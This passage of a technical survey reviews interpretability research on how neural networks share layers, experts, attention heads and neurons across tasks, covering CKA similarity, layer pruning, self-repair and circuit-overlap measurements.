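A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every token position, so it could compute $a+b$ at one position and $c+d$ at another without learning addition twice, but this reuse isn't guaranteed. Csordás and colleagues trained a transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, then trained a mask to keep only the weights needed for some of the commands. With only those weights, the transformer did badly on new combinations that followed the same rules, so it had used some weights only for particular combinations.

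## Layers and experts treated as single units

Studies of larger networks often treat whole layers as single units. Researchers have compared layers' activity, removed layers, swapped them, and replaced several with one. Many of these experiments suggest that neighbouring layers do much the same thing, but the results depend heavily on the test and the task.

### Maps of similar layers

Two layers can have different numbers of units, and the fifth unit in one has no particular connection to the fifth unit in the other. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing how each layer relates the same inputs to one another. Let each row of a matrix $X$ contain one layer's activity on one input, after subtracting each unit's mean. Then $K = XX^\top$ contains a similarity score for every pair of inputs. If $L = YY^\top$ is the same matrix for another layer,

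$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 when the two sets of similarity scores are proportional, and rotating a layer's activity does not change it.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, computed CKA for every pair of layers in ResNets, image networks in which groups of layers add their output to a running sum, as transformer layers do. When the networks were deep or wide enough, a long stretch of consecutive layers had almost the same representation. They call this "block structure", although the boundaries come from measurements, not the architecture. Narrower networks also developed it when trained on less data, so it seems to depend on a network's size relative to its training set.

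The layers in this stretch also seemed to contribute little. Linear probes, simple classifiers each trained on one layer's activity, hardly became more accurate from one layer to the next. Nguyen and colleagues could delete several groups of layers from the middle of the network with little loss of accuracy, but they could not do this in networks without the block structure.

However, a high CKA can come from a small part of what the layers represent. We can split each layer's activity into principal components, which are independent patterns of variation across the inputs, ordered by how much variance they explain. With components $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the two layers, and variances $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$,

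$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Suppose two layers each have one component with variance 9 and nine with variance 1, and they share only the large component. Then their CKA is 81/90 = 0.9, even though half of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer.

Something like this happens in the ResNets. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* that a few "dominant datapoints" produce the first principal component in these layers. Most images have small values on this component, but some have values orders of magnitude above the median. These high-value images all had blue backgrounds in one network, but they had white backgrounds in another network with the same architecture and different starting weights.

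When the researchers left the most dominant 10% of images out of the CKA calculation, the block structure disappeared in all three of the 164-layer networks they examined. For one network, leaving out 1% was enough. Penalising large first components during training also prevented the block structure from forming, without reducing accuracy.

The earlier paper had noted that each layer in the stretch still transforms its input. Its units switch on and off about as often as those elsewhere in the network. The map therefore overstates how alike these layers are on most images. The deletion experiment measured accuracy rather than CKA, so it is separate evidence that some of these layers are redundant. Both papers studied large networks trained on small image collections, so layers in language models may be similar for a different reason.

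### Removing and swapping layers in language models

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that Gromov and colleagues (2024) removed half of a language model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a measure based on multiple-choice exam questions, but that this harmed its mathematics. The paper also describes work by Lad and colleagues showing that models tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers, except near the beginning and end of the network.

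Two layers can do unrelated work and still be interchangeable in order, so swapping them doesn't test whether a copy of one could replace the other. Suppose the layers add $f(h)$ and $g(h)$ to the residual stream $h$, and neither responds to what the other adds. The result is $h + f(h) + g(h)$ in either order. Replacing the second layer with a copy of the first gives $h + 2f(h)$, which could be completely wrong.

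Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared these tests using the KL divergence, a measure of how much an intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. For layers $i$ and $j$, the two distances are

$$d_{\mathrm{repl}}=\max\big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\big),\qquad d_{\mathrm{swap}}=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j})$$

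where $p$ is the original model's prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over prompts. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.10, while the first two layers had a distance of 2.60. The mean again hides some variation. For the most similar pair it was 0.036, but on the worst prompt the divergence was 0.25, about seven times as large.

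The choice of test also affected which layers looked safe to remove. In Qwen3-8B, CKA selected layer 7, and removing it raised perplexity (the exponential of the mean loss per token) by 9.6%. The swap test selected layer 17, and removing that raised perplexity by only 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% using CKA and 10.2% using the swap test. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removals guided by swapping and by replacement raised perplexity by about the same amount. Garcia also reports that averaging two layers' weights can severely damage the model even when both distances are small. These are one independent researcher's measurements on a few models, but they are enough to show that whether layers count as similar depends on the test.

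Whether a layer is redundant depends on which other layers are missing and what replaces them. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested every subset of layer groups in models from four families, about 53,000 pruned models. The best groups to remove were in separate parts of the network when nothing replaced them, but formed one continuous stretch when a linear map did.

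Csordás, Manning and Potts looked more closely at what late layers do by running Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and skipping one layer at a time. If a layer $\ell$ normally adds $c_\ell$ to the residual stream and adds $\bar{c}_\ell$ when an earlier layer is skipped, its relative change is $\|c_\ell-\bar{c}_\ell\|/\|c_\ell\|$. They took the largest change over all tokens and problems, since an average might miss layers that matter only occasionally.

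Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed what later layers added, but it affected the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The researchers also skipped layers only at earlier token positions and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping second-half layers this way had very little effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that late layers mostly refine the current prediction independently of one another, and do not compute intermediate results that later tokens reuse.

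Csordás, Manning and Potts also found no sign that the model used more of its depth for harder problems or questions with more reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports underused depth in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, but cautions that measures of effective depth still need better validation. Underused layers still contribute, since Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the late layers matter for the current prediction.

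### A few layers in place of many

If neighbouring layers do similar work, a network might have a shorter description in which one layer runs several times. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested this on vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They divided the twelve layers of a model called DINOv2 into groups by similarity and trained one new layer to stand in for each group. With three groups, the replacement is

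$$B_3^{\,2}\circ B_2^{\,3}\circ B_1^{\,7}$$

so the first new layer $B_1$ runs seven times, the second three times, and the third twice. They trained these layers to reproduce the model's activity after every original layer as well as its final output.

In *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) instead replaced each group with a new layer that runs only once. Both teams tested the resulting networks on ImageNet classification and on ADE20k, where a network labels every pixel and is scored on the overlap between predicted and true regions.

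| Network | Replacement for its 12 layers | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2 repeated layers | 84.5 → 81.2 | 47.5 → 39.6 |
| DINOv2 | 3 repeated layers | 84.5 → 83.0 | 47.5 → 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 4 repeated layers | 84.5 → 83.2 | 47.5 → 43.6 |
| DINOv2 | 6 layers, each run once | 84.6 → 84.2 | 47.3 → 42.9 |
| DINOv3 | 6 layers, each run once | 85.2 → 84.4 | 54.9 → 47.4 |

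The repeated layers come from Jacobs and colleagues and the others from Tomar and colleagues. Three repeated layers preserve 98% of DINOv2's accuracy on classification but only 91% on pixel labelling. This is probably because classification can rely on a summary of the whole image, while labelling pixels requires accurate information about each patch.

Jacobs and colleagues take their result as evidence that the trained network reuses a small set of computations. One experiment supports their choice of groups, since swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, while swapping in one from another group ruined the model. But repeated layers reproduced the activity of untrained vision transformers even better than that of trained ones, so a good fit does not show that training produced the repetition. Each new layer also receives a learned signal indicating which original layer to reproduce,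 so its repetitions are not identical.

Tomar and colleagues argue that similar layers may not be repeating the same operation, since neighbouring layers have similar outputs whenever each makes only a small change to the residual stream. Their own replacement works about as well on ImageNet without any repetition. DINOv2 therefore has at least two short descriptions that classify images almost equally well, one with a few repeated layers and one with none. Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in networks that compute XOR.

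### Small average losses and large losses on particular tasks

A small average drop in performance can hide the loss of a specific ability. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several language models, then trained the pruned models on answers generated by the originals. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90% of its original performance on classification tasks, which only require scoring a fixed set of answers, but 63.4% on tasks that require writing out a solution, such as maths and programming.

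Training specifically on the GSM8K problems did not restore the models' original accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% after pruning to 51.5% at best, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, while Mistral-7B's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Much more training might help, but a different Llama model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens still performed poorly.

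Long answers give a model more chances to go wrong, so a low score could simply mean that the pruned model no longer writes coherently. Shrestha and colleagues checked this by removing one layer at a time, asking questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama sharply reduced accuracy even when only the first token counted. In other models, removing certain layers caused many more errors in matching parentheses in code. Summarisation remained mostly stable, so testing only summarisation would have made several of these layers seem dispensable.

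How important a layer seems also depends on how researchers score the task. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. Only the earliest layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but removing middle and later layers also hurt performance substantially when the models had to write an answer.

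On GSM8K, removing certain single layers from Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. One of these was the last layer, where removing certain single heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, but most heads made little difference. Calling the whole layer a reasoning layer would therefore be misleading.

In these experiments, the first few layers were important for looking up stored pairs, choosing sensible sentence endings and doing maths, so these tasks share some layers. But every later layer receives the first layers' output, so making that output unusable would damage almost any task. Removing a layer cannot show whether the tasks depend on the same heads, neurons or weights inside it.

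### Many paths through one network

Residual connections help explain why removing a layer is often tolerable. In a simple chain of layers, all information has to pass through every layer. A residual connection also carries information around each block. The simplified two-head transformer that Ferrando and colleagues describe has four paths. With $n$ such blocks, whose matrices are $W_1$ to $W_n$, the network computes

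$$(I+W_n)\cdots(I+W_2)(I+W_1)$$

applied to the embedding, where the identity matrix $I$ represents skipping a block. Each block doubles the number of paths, so there are $2^n$. Veit, Wilber and Belongie described residual networks as behaving like "ensembles of relatively shallow networks" in the title of a 2016 paper.

GPT-2 small has 24 blocks if attention and MLP blocks are counted separately, and therefore 16,777,216 paths. About 94% of them pass through between 8 and 16 blocks. Deleting one block removes half of the paths but leaves 8,388,608.

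The number of paths left after removing layers is a poor guide to how well a network will work. Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers leaves $2^{24}$ of $2^{32}$ paths through whole layers, or one in 256. Yet after retraining, the model kept nearly 90% of its performance on classification tasks. Either most paths must contribute little, or the remaining paths must be able to compensate for the lost ones.

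The output of a real network is also not a sum of separate contributions from its paths, because its blocks are nonlinear. Suppose the input is 1, the first block adds 1, and the second adds however much its input exceeds 1. The second block would add nothing if it received only the original input or only the first block's output, since each equals 1. In the network it receives their sum, 2, and adds 1, so this contribution can't be assigned to either path alone.

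Half of all paths pass through any given block, so two tasks that depend on the same layer might use different routes before and after it. They would then share a component but not a pathway. The same could be true of tasks whose circuits include the same MLP block.

### Self-repair

An ablation can also have a small effect because the rest of the network changes in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in a language model, another often compensated. They also found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the score of the most likely next token. The compensation occurred in models trained without dropout, so they had not learned it from training with parts missing.

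The second mechanism can make an important layer look minor. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 points to the correct token's score, and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 2, for a net increase of 1. If we ablate the attention layer, the MLP layer no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 1 point, even though the attention layer directly contributed 3.

Both numbers are correct. The direct contribution of 3 is what the layer writes towards the answer, and the drop of 1 is what the model loses without the layer, after later layers respond. A study that reports only the drop cannot distinguish this layer from one that contributes 1 point directly and whose removal causes no response in later layers.

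Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on a broad range of text. On the 2% of tokens where a head had the largest direct effect, they replaced its output with the output it produced on a different input. Later layers compensated in several models, but the compensation was imperfect, noisy and varied from head to head. They traced part of this compensation to a few MLP neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

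"Repair" suggests that the network responds to damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later parts are only doing what they always do. They propose that a later part's response follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal that the researcher manipulates, $\gamma_r$ is how strongly part $r$ responds to it, and $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the part does when $\lambda$ is zero. In the example above, the MLP layer has $\mathrm{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -2/3$. It subtracts 2 when the signal is 3, and nothing when the signal is 0. Weakening the signal to 1.5 would make it subtract 1.

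In four models, 68 of 81 later directions followed such a line on a task of judging factual statements. This is good evidence for the explanation on that task. The explanation may not account for everything earlier researchers called self-repair, especially cases where a different attention head takes over.

Self-repair can also hide the fact that two tasks use the same layer. If only one task has a backup elsewhere, ablating the layer will harm only the other task and make the layer look specific to it. If removing a layer does little damage, the model can do the tested tasks nearly as well without it, but the layer may still contribute in the intact model.

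### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models have another kind of ready-made unit. As *What Gets Activated* (2026) describes, a small network called a router assigns each expert a score for the current token, and only the $K$ experts with the highest scores run. With router weights $W_g$ and token representation $h$, the layer computes

$$G(h)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_g h),\qquad \text{output}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K}G_i(h)\,e_i(h)$$

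where $e_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$ and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. $K$ is typically between 2 and 6. Experts are convenient to study as modules because researchers can read the router's choices directly.

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measures specialisation by comparing an expert's mean routing weight on Hebrew text with its mean weight on English text. If the relative difference exceeds 0.1, the expert counts as specialised in the language with the higher weight; otherwise it counts as shared. By this measure, 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model had a language preference before any fine-tuning, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

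An expert counts as "shared" in this sense if it is used about equally for both languages, however rarely it runs. For example, an expert that receives 0.1% of the routing weight in each language would count as shared. The study also averages the index across layers. Experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks, so if the average combines them by number, an expert used mostly for one language could cancel out an expert used mostly for the other, and both would look less specialised than they are.

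Language may be too broad a category for describing experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes them as specialists in narrow operations, such as joining parts of words in early layers or enforcing formatting rules in late ones. An expert that completes word endings could activate mostly on one language because of its grammar, or about equally on two languages if it handles similar endings in both.

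Some models include experts that process every token by design, but none of these results shows whether routed experts in other models end up processing nearly all inputs. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often each expert runs on a wide range of text, then ablate the most frequently used ones. The ablations are needed to test whether any task depends on those experts, because a routing weight measures only how much of an expert's output enters the residual stream.

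## Attention heads and MLP blocks that serve several tasks

Most research on how tasks share components in language models uses units smaller than layers. Researchers find a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks for each of several tasks and compare the components in each circuit. Some pairs of tasks share most of their components. It is harder to say whether the model solves both tasks in the same way, and the answer depends on how researchers find circuits and how large the components are.

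### How researchers find a circuit

The usual method needs pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a nearly identical corrupted prompt with a different correct answer. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), which uses sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Swapping the names in part of the sentence changes the correct answer but keeps the template the same.

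Activation patching applies the interchange interventions described earlier to one component at a time. Researchers run the model on the clean prompt but replace the component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. If the right answer's score falls sharply, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Path patching works more selectively, changing only what one component passes to another. Researchers typically start with the heads that directly affect the answer, then work backwards to the heads that influence those.

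Patching requires a separate run for every component. For a single prompt in Google's Gemma 2 2B, that means 234 runs for the heads and MLP blocks, or 239,616 for the neurons. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients. In the version that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe, edge attribution patching (EAP) gives component $c$ the score

$$\hat{e}_c=\big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)^\top\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

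where $a_c$ is the component's output, $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer.

EAP fails when the gradient at the clean prompt is zero. Suppose a component's activity is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the answer's score equals that activity up to a maximum of 1. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If the activity at these points is 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the mean is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change in activity, −3, gives an estimate of −1.2, which is close to the true change of −1.

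*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that EAP's circuits were less faithful than EAP-IG's, although both overlapped heavily with circuits researchers had found by patching. Two circuits can therefore share many components and still differ in whether they reproduce the behaviour. The paper recommends comparing mechanisms by faithfulness instead of overlap.

Relevance patching (RelP), another approximation, also multiplies an activity difference by a gradient, but it holds some quantities, such as the attention weights, constant when computing the gradient. Other researchers train a mask with a switch for each component, much as Csordás and colleagues did for weights.

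### How the baseline changes the score

Barez and colleagues measure sufficiency, or how well a circuit works alone, as a simple ratio of scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also subtracts a baseline, and calls the result faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x)-m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x)-m(\varnothing,x)]}$$

Here $m$ is a performance score, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.4 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 2.4/3 = 0.8. Dividing 3.4 by 4 without subtracting the baseline would give 0.85.

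*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation. Researchers choose the size of the units, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what replacement value to use, and which token positions to change. They also choose whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it in a corrupted run, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies the paper compares made all six choices the same way.

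Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, while mean ablation removes only what varies across the prompts used to compute the mean. The next word in IOI prompts is always a name, so mean ablation can leave that information in the model, and the circuit only has to choose between names. Under zero ablation, the circuit may also have to work out that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

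Wang and colleagues reported that the best-known circuit, the IOI circuit they found in GPT-2 small, recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues report in a forum post that this score rises with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and that they needed only about four prompts to reproduce 87%. They suspect that means over so few prompts are noisy and push the model towards particular wrong answers. The score also depends on which name comes first in the sentence.

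Later work gives mixed evidence on how much the baseline matters:

- In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model sees sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. Ablating the heads that add the extra one returned it to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt.
- *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found scores more variable under zero ablation. For several languages, a comparison set of heads in a Llama model preserved the most accuracy when the researchers zeroed all other heads, yet removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing interference.
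- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the heads that take over when others fail, the self-repair described earlier. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by a conditional method scored at least 0.94 with all four baselines tried.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than patching in activity from other prompts, but notes that it can put the model in states it never normally reaches. A commenter on the forum post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises a more serious problem. When a search can ablate a very large number of parts, it can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel, leaving a tiny circuit that gives the right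 answer for the wrong reason.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. This is some evidence that the circuits didn't do well by chance, but a circuit made of components that every task needs would also pass the test.

### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

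In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave the best-known early evidence that different tasks share components. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task whose prompt describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small does badly on Colored Objects.

They found that the model handles both tasks in three steps. First, some heads detect a repeated word, which is a name in IOI and the object in Colored Objects. The second step differs between the tasks. In IOI, "inhibition heads" stop later heads from attending to the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer heads" collect information about which object the question concerns. Finally, "mover heads" copy the chosen name or colour into the prediction.

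Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage and found that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one, or 78%. Four heads were only in the IOI circuit (three inhibition heads and one that lowers the score of the repeated name), and three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so random sets the size of these circuits (29 and 28 heads) would share about two.

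Blocking the content gatherer heads' access to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers gave 49.9%.

The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their signal over all the colours and so did not help. When Merullo and colleagues made four middle-layer heads behave more as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads responded as they do in the IOI circuit. This result is better evidence than the overlap alone because it shows that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works in both tasks, though not that the unmodified model uses that connection successfully in Colored Objects.

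Merullo and colleagues point out that tasks do not always share attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for judging which number is greater has essentially no heads in common with the IOI circuit, although the two circuits were found in separate studies. Merullo and colleagues also patched only paths between attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute their outputs, so their 78% overlap figure does not show whether the tasks share MLP blocks.

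### Circuits for related operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied tasks that are more clearly related. They trained a transformer of about 58 million parameters on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, or repeating its last symbol. Repeating a whole string, for example, is the same as copying it twice.

They found each circuit by training a mask $m$ over the individual outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, keeping the model's weights fixed. The training objective was

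$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the full model's, and the second penalises keeping many units. The method was tested on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs for four of the operations, and it recovered every neuron in the known circuits.

The circuits for the six operations on single strings all scored above 0.94 out of 1 for faithfulness on their own tasks. Several of them, including those for repeating the string or its last symbol, also did well at plain copying. Because many operations give the same output at most positions, Mondorf and colleagues also calculated scores using only the positions where the answers differ. They found notable overlap between the circuits for similar string operations, and could combine circuits using set operations to handle tasks beyond those of the originals.

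The ablation baseline makes these results harder to interpret. The replacement values were means over prompts for the circuit's own operation, even when the researchers tested the circuit on another operation. These prompts all name the same operation, so their means can give the model information about which operation to perform. A circuit may do well on its own task partly because of this information, and badly on another task because the means encode the wrong operation.

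### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani made the broadest comparison. They asked whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across prompts, and whether they are specific to their task. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in a passage (CopyColors), and the easy and hard subsets of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B.

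For each of 1,000 prompts $i$ per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They then set the outputs of $S$ to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They define necessity as the accuracy after ablating a random control set of the same size minus the accuracy after ablating $S$, all divided by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the control set, and 30% without $S$, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5.

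To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ from ablating task $B$'s circuit. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that ablating the other tasks' circuits does as much damage to a task, on average, as ablating its own. They also measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Lee and colleagues limited this ratio in their decompositionality test.

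| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to one task. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. This pattern is the same with mean ablation as with zero ablation, so it does not seem to come from the choice of baseline.

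To look for task-specific parts, Li and Subramani split each pair of component-level circuits into a shared core and the parts found in only one of them. For this test they kept only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except Addition. Ablating the exclusive parts usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as their own. For Addition, however, ablating the exclusive parts removed 95% of the accuracy on that task but only 25% on the others. So components can be specific to a task, and this method can detect such components.

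The two attribution methods often disagree about which components matter. Their scores for the same prompt had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. For the same task, their component-level circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The contrast between components and neurons appears with both methods, so it deserves more confidence than any particular list of shared components.

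### How the size of the units creates overlap

Much of the overlap in the Gemma models arises because their circuits draw mostly on the same small set of MLP blocks. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, but they make up 93.5% of the circuits found with EAP-IG, and 98.5% in the instruction-tuned version.

Two circuits of 23 components each, drawn only from the 26 MLP blocks, must share at least 20 blocks whatever the tasks are, because each circuit leaves out only three. Their Jaccard index is therefore at least 20/26 ≈ 0.77. Two random sets of 23 from all 234 components would share only 23 × 23/234 ≈ 2.3 on average, for an index of about 0.05.

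The circuits for Gemma 2 2B share 19 to 21 components with another task's circuit on average. This is far more overlap than random sets of components would have, but about what we should expect given that nearly all the circuits' components are MLP blocks.

High reuse can arise in the same way. Suppose each prompt's circuit were a random 24 of the 26 blocks. Every block would then appear in about 92% of the circuits, so the task's circuit would contain all 26 and reuse would be 100%.

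Large units also weaken the ablation tests. A model with 23 of its 26 MLP blocks ablated will probably fail at almost every task, so any specificity gap will be small. The random control also can't work as intended. Li and Subramani designed it to have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn only from components outside the circuit, but Gemma's Addition circuit contains 24 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the control. The high necessity of these circuits may therefore show mainly that MLP blocks matter more than heads.

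MLP blocks unsurprisingly score highly, because each block's attribution score combines the contributions of all its neurons (9,216 in Gemma 2 2B). RelP selects more attention heads in the Gemma models, where the specificity gap rises to about 13 points.

But counting does not explain everything. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 MLP blocks among 700 components, and its circuits are a more even mixture of attention heads and MLP blocks, yet its specificity gap is also close to zero. All six tasks share 17 components in this model, including 14 MLP blocks. The circuit with the fewest MLP blocks has about 16, so 14 is close to the most that all six could share. If the same number of blocks were picked at random for each circuit, all six would share only about three. The same blocks therefore rank highly for every task, perhaps because they do general work such as turning tokens into a useful form.

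The other three shared components are attention heads. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attends mostly to the prompt itself, including the digits in Addition and the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the marker and the prompt. A head that attends to the important tokens in every task could still process them differently in each one.

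Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance, and then declined. The same components can evidently recur from prompt to prompt before a model has learned the task, so their recurrence is weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for it.

### Smaller units

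The counting problem doesn't arise for neurons, because a circuit contains only a small fraction of them. In Gemma 2 2B, two tasks' neuron circuits share about 92 neurons on average. Random circuits of the sizes that Li and Subramani report would share about 15. The overlap is small compared with the circuits, which average over 2,000 neurons, but about six times what chance would give.

Low reuse limits what we can conclude from comparing tasks. The task's circuit covers only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, so the comparison omits most of the neurons involved in any one answer, as well as all the attention heads. Two tasks could share a mechanism that depends on heads, or on different neurons for different prompts, and still have neuron circuits that hardly overlap.

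Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI, for example, did not lower accuracy. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a layer's activity using a few active features out of many. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features reduced the correct name's probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

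In this model, autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in both consistency and specificity, although researchers train autoencoders to find meaningful units. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with over 90% on every task for components. Addition accounted for most of the features' improvement over neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, which makes them easier to inspect. Li and Subramani tested features in only one model, and none of their models had more than about four billion parameters.

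### A common part in different lists of heads

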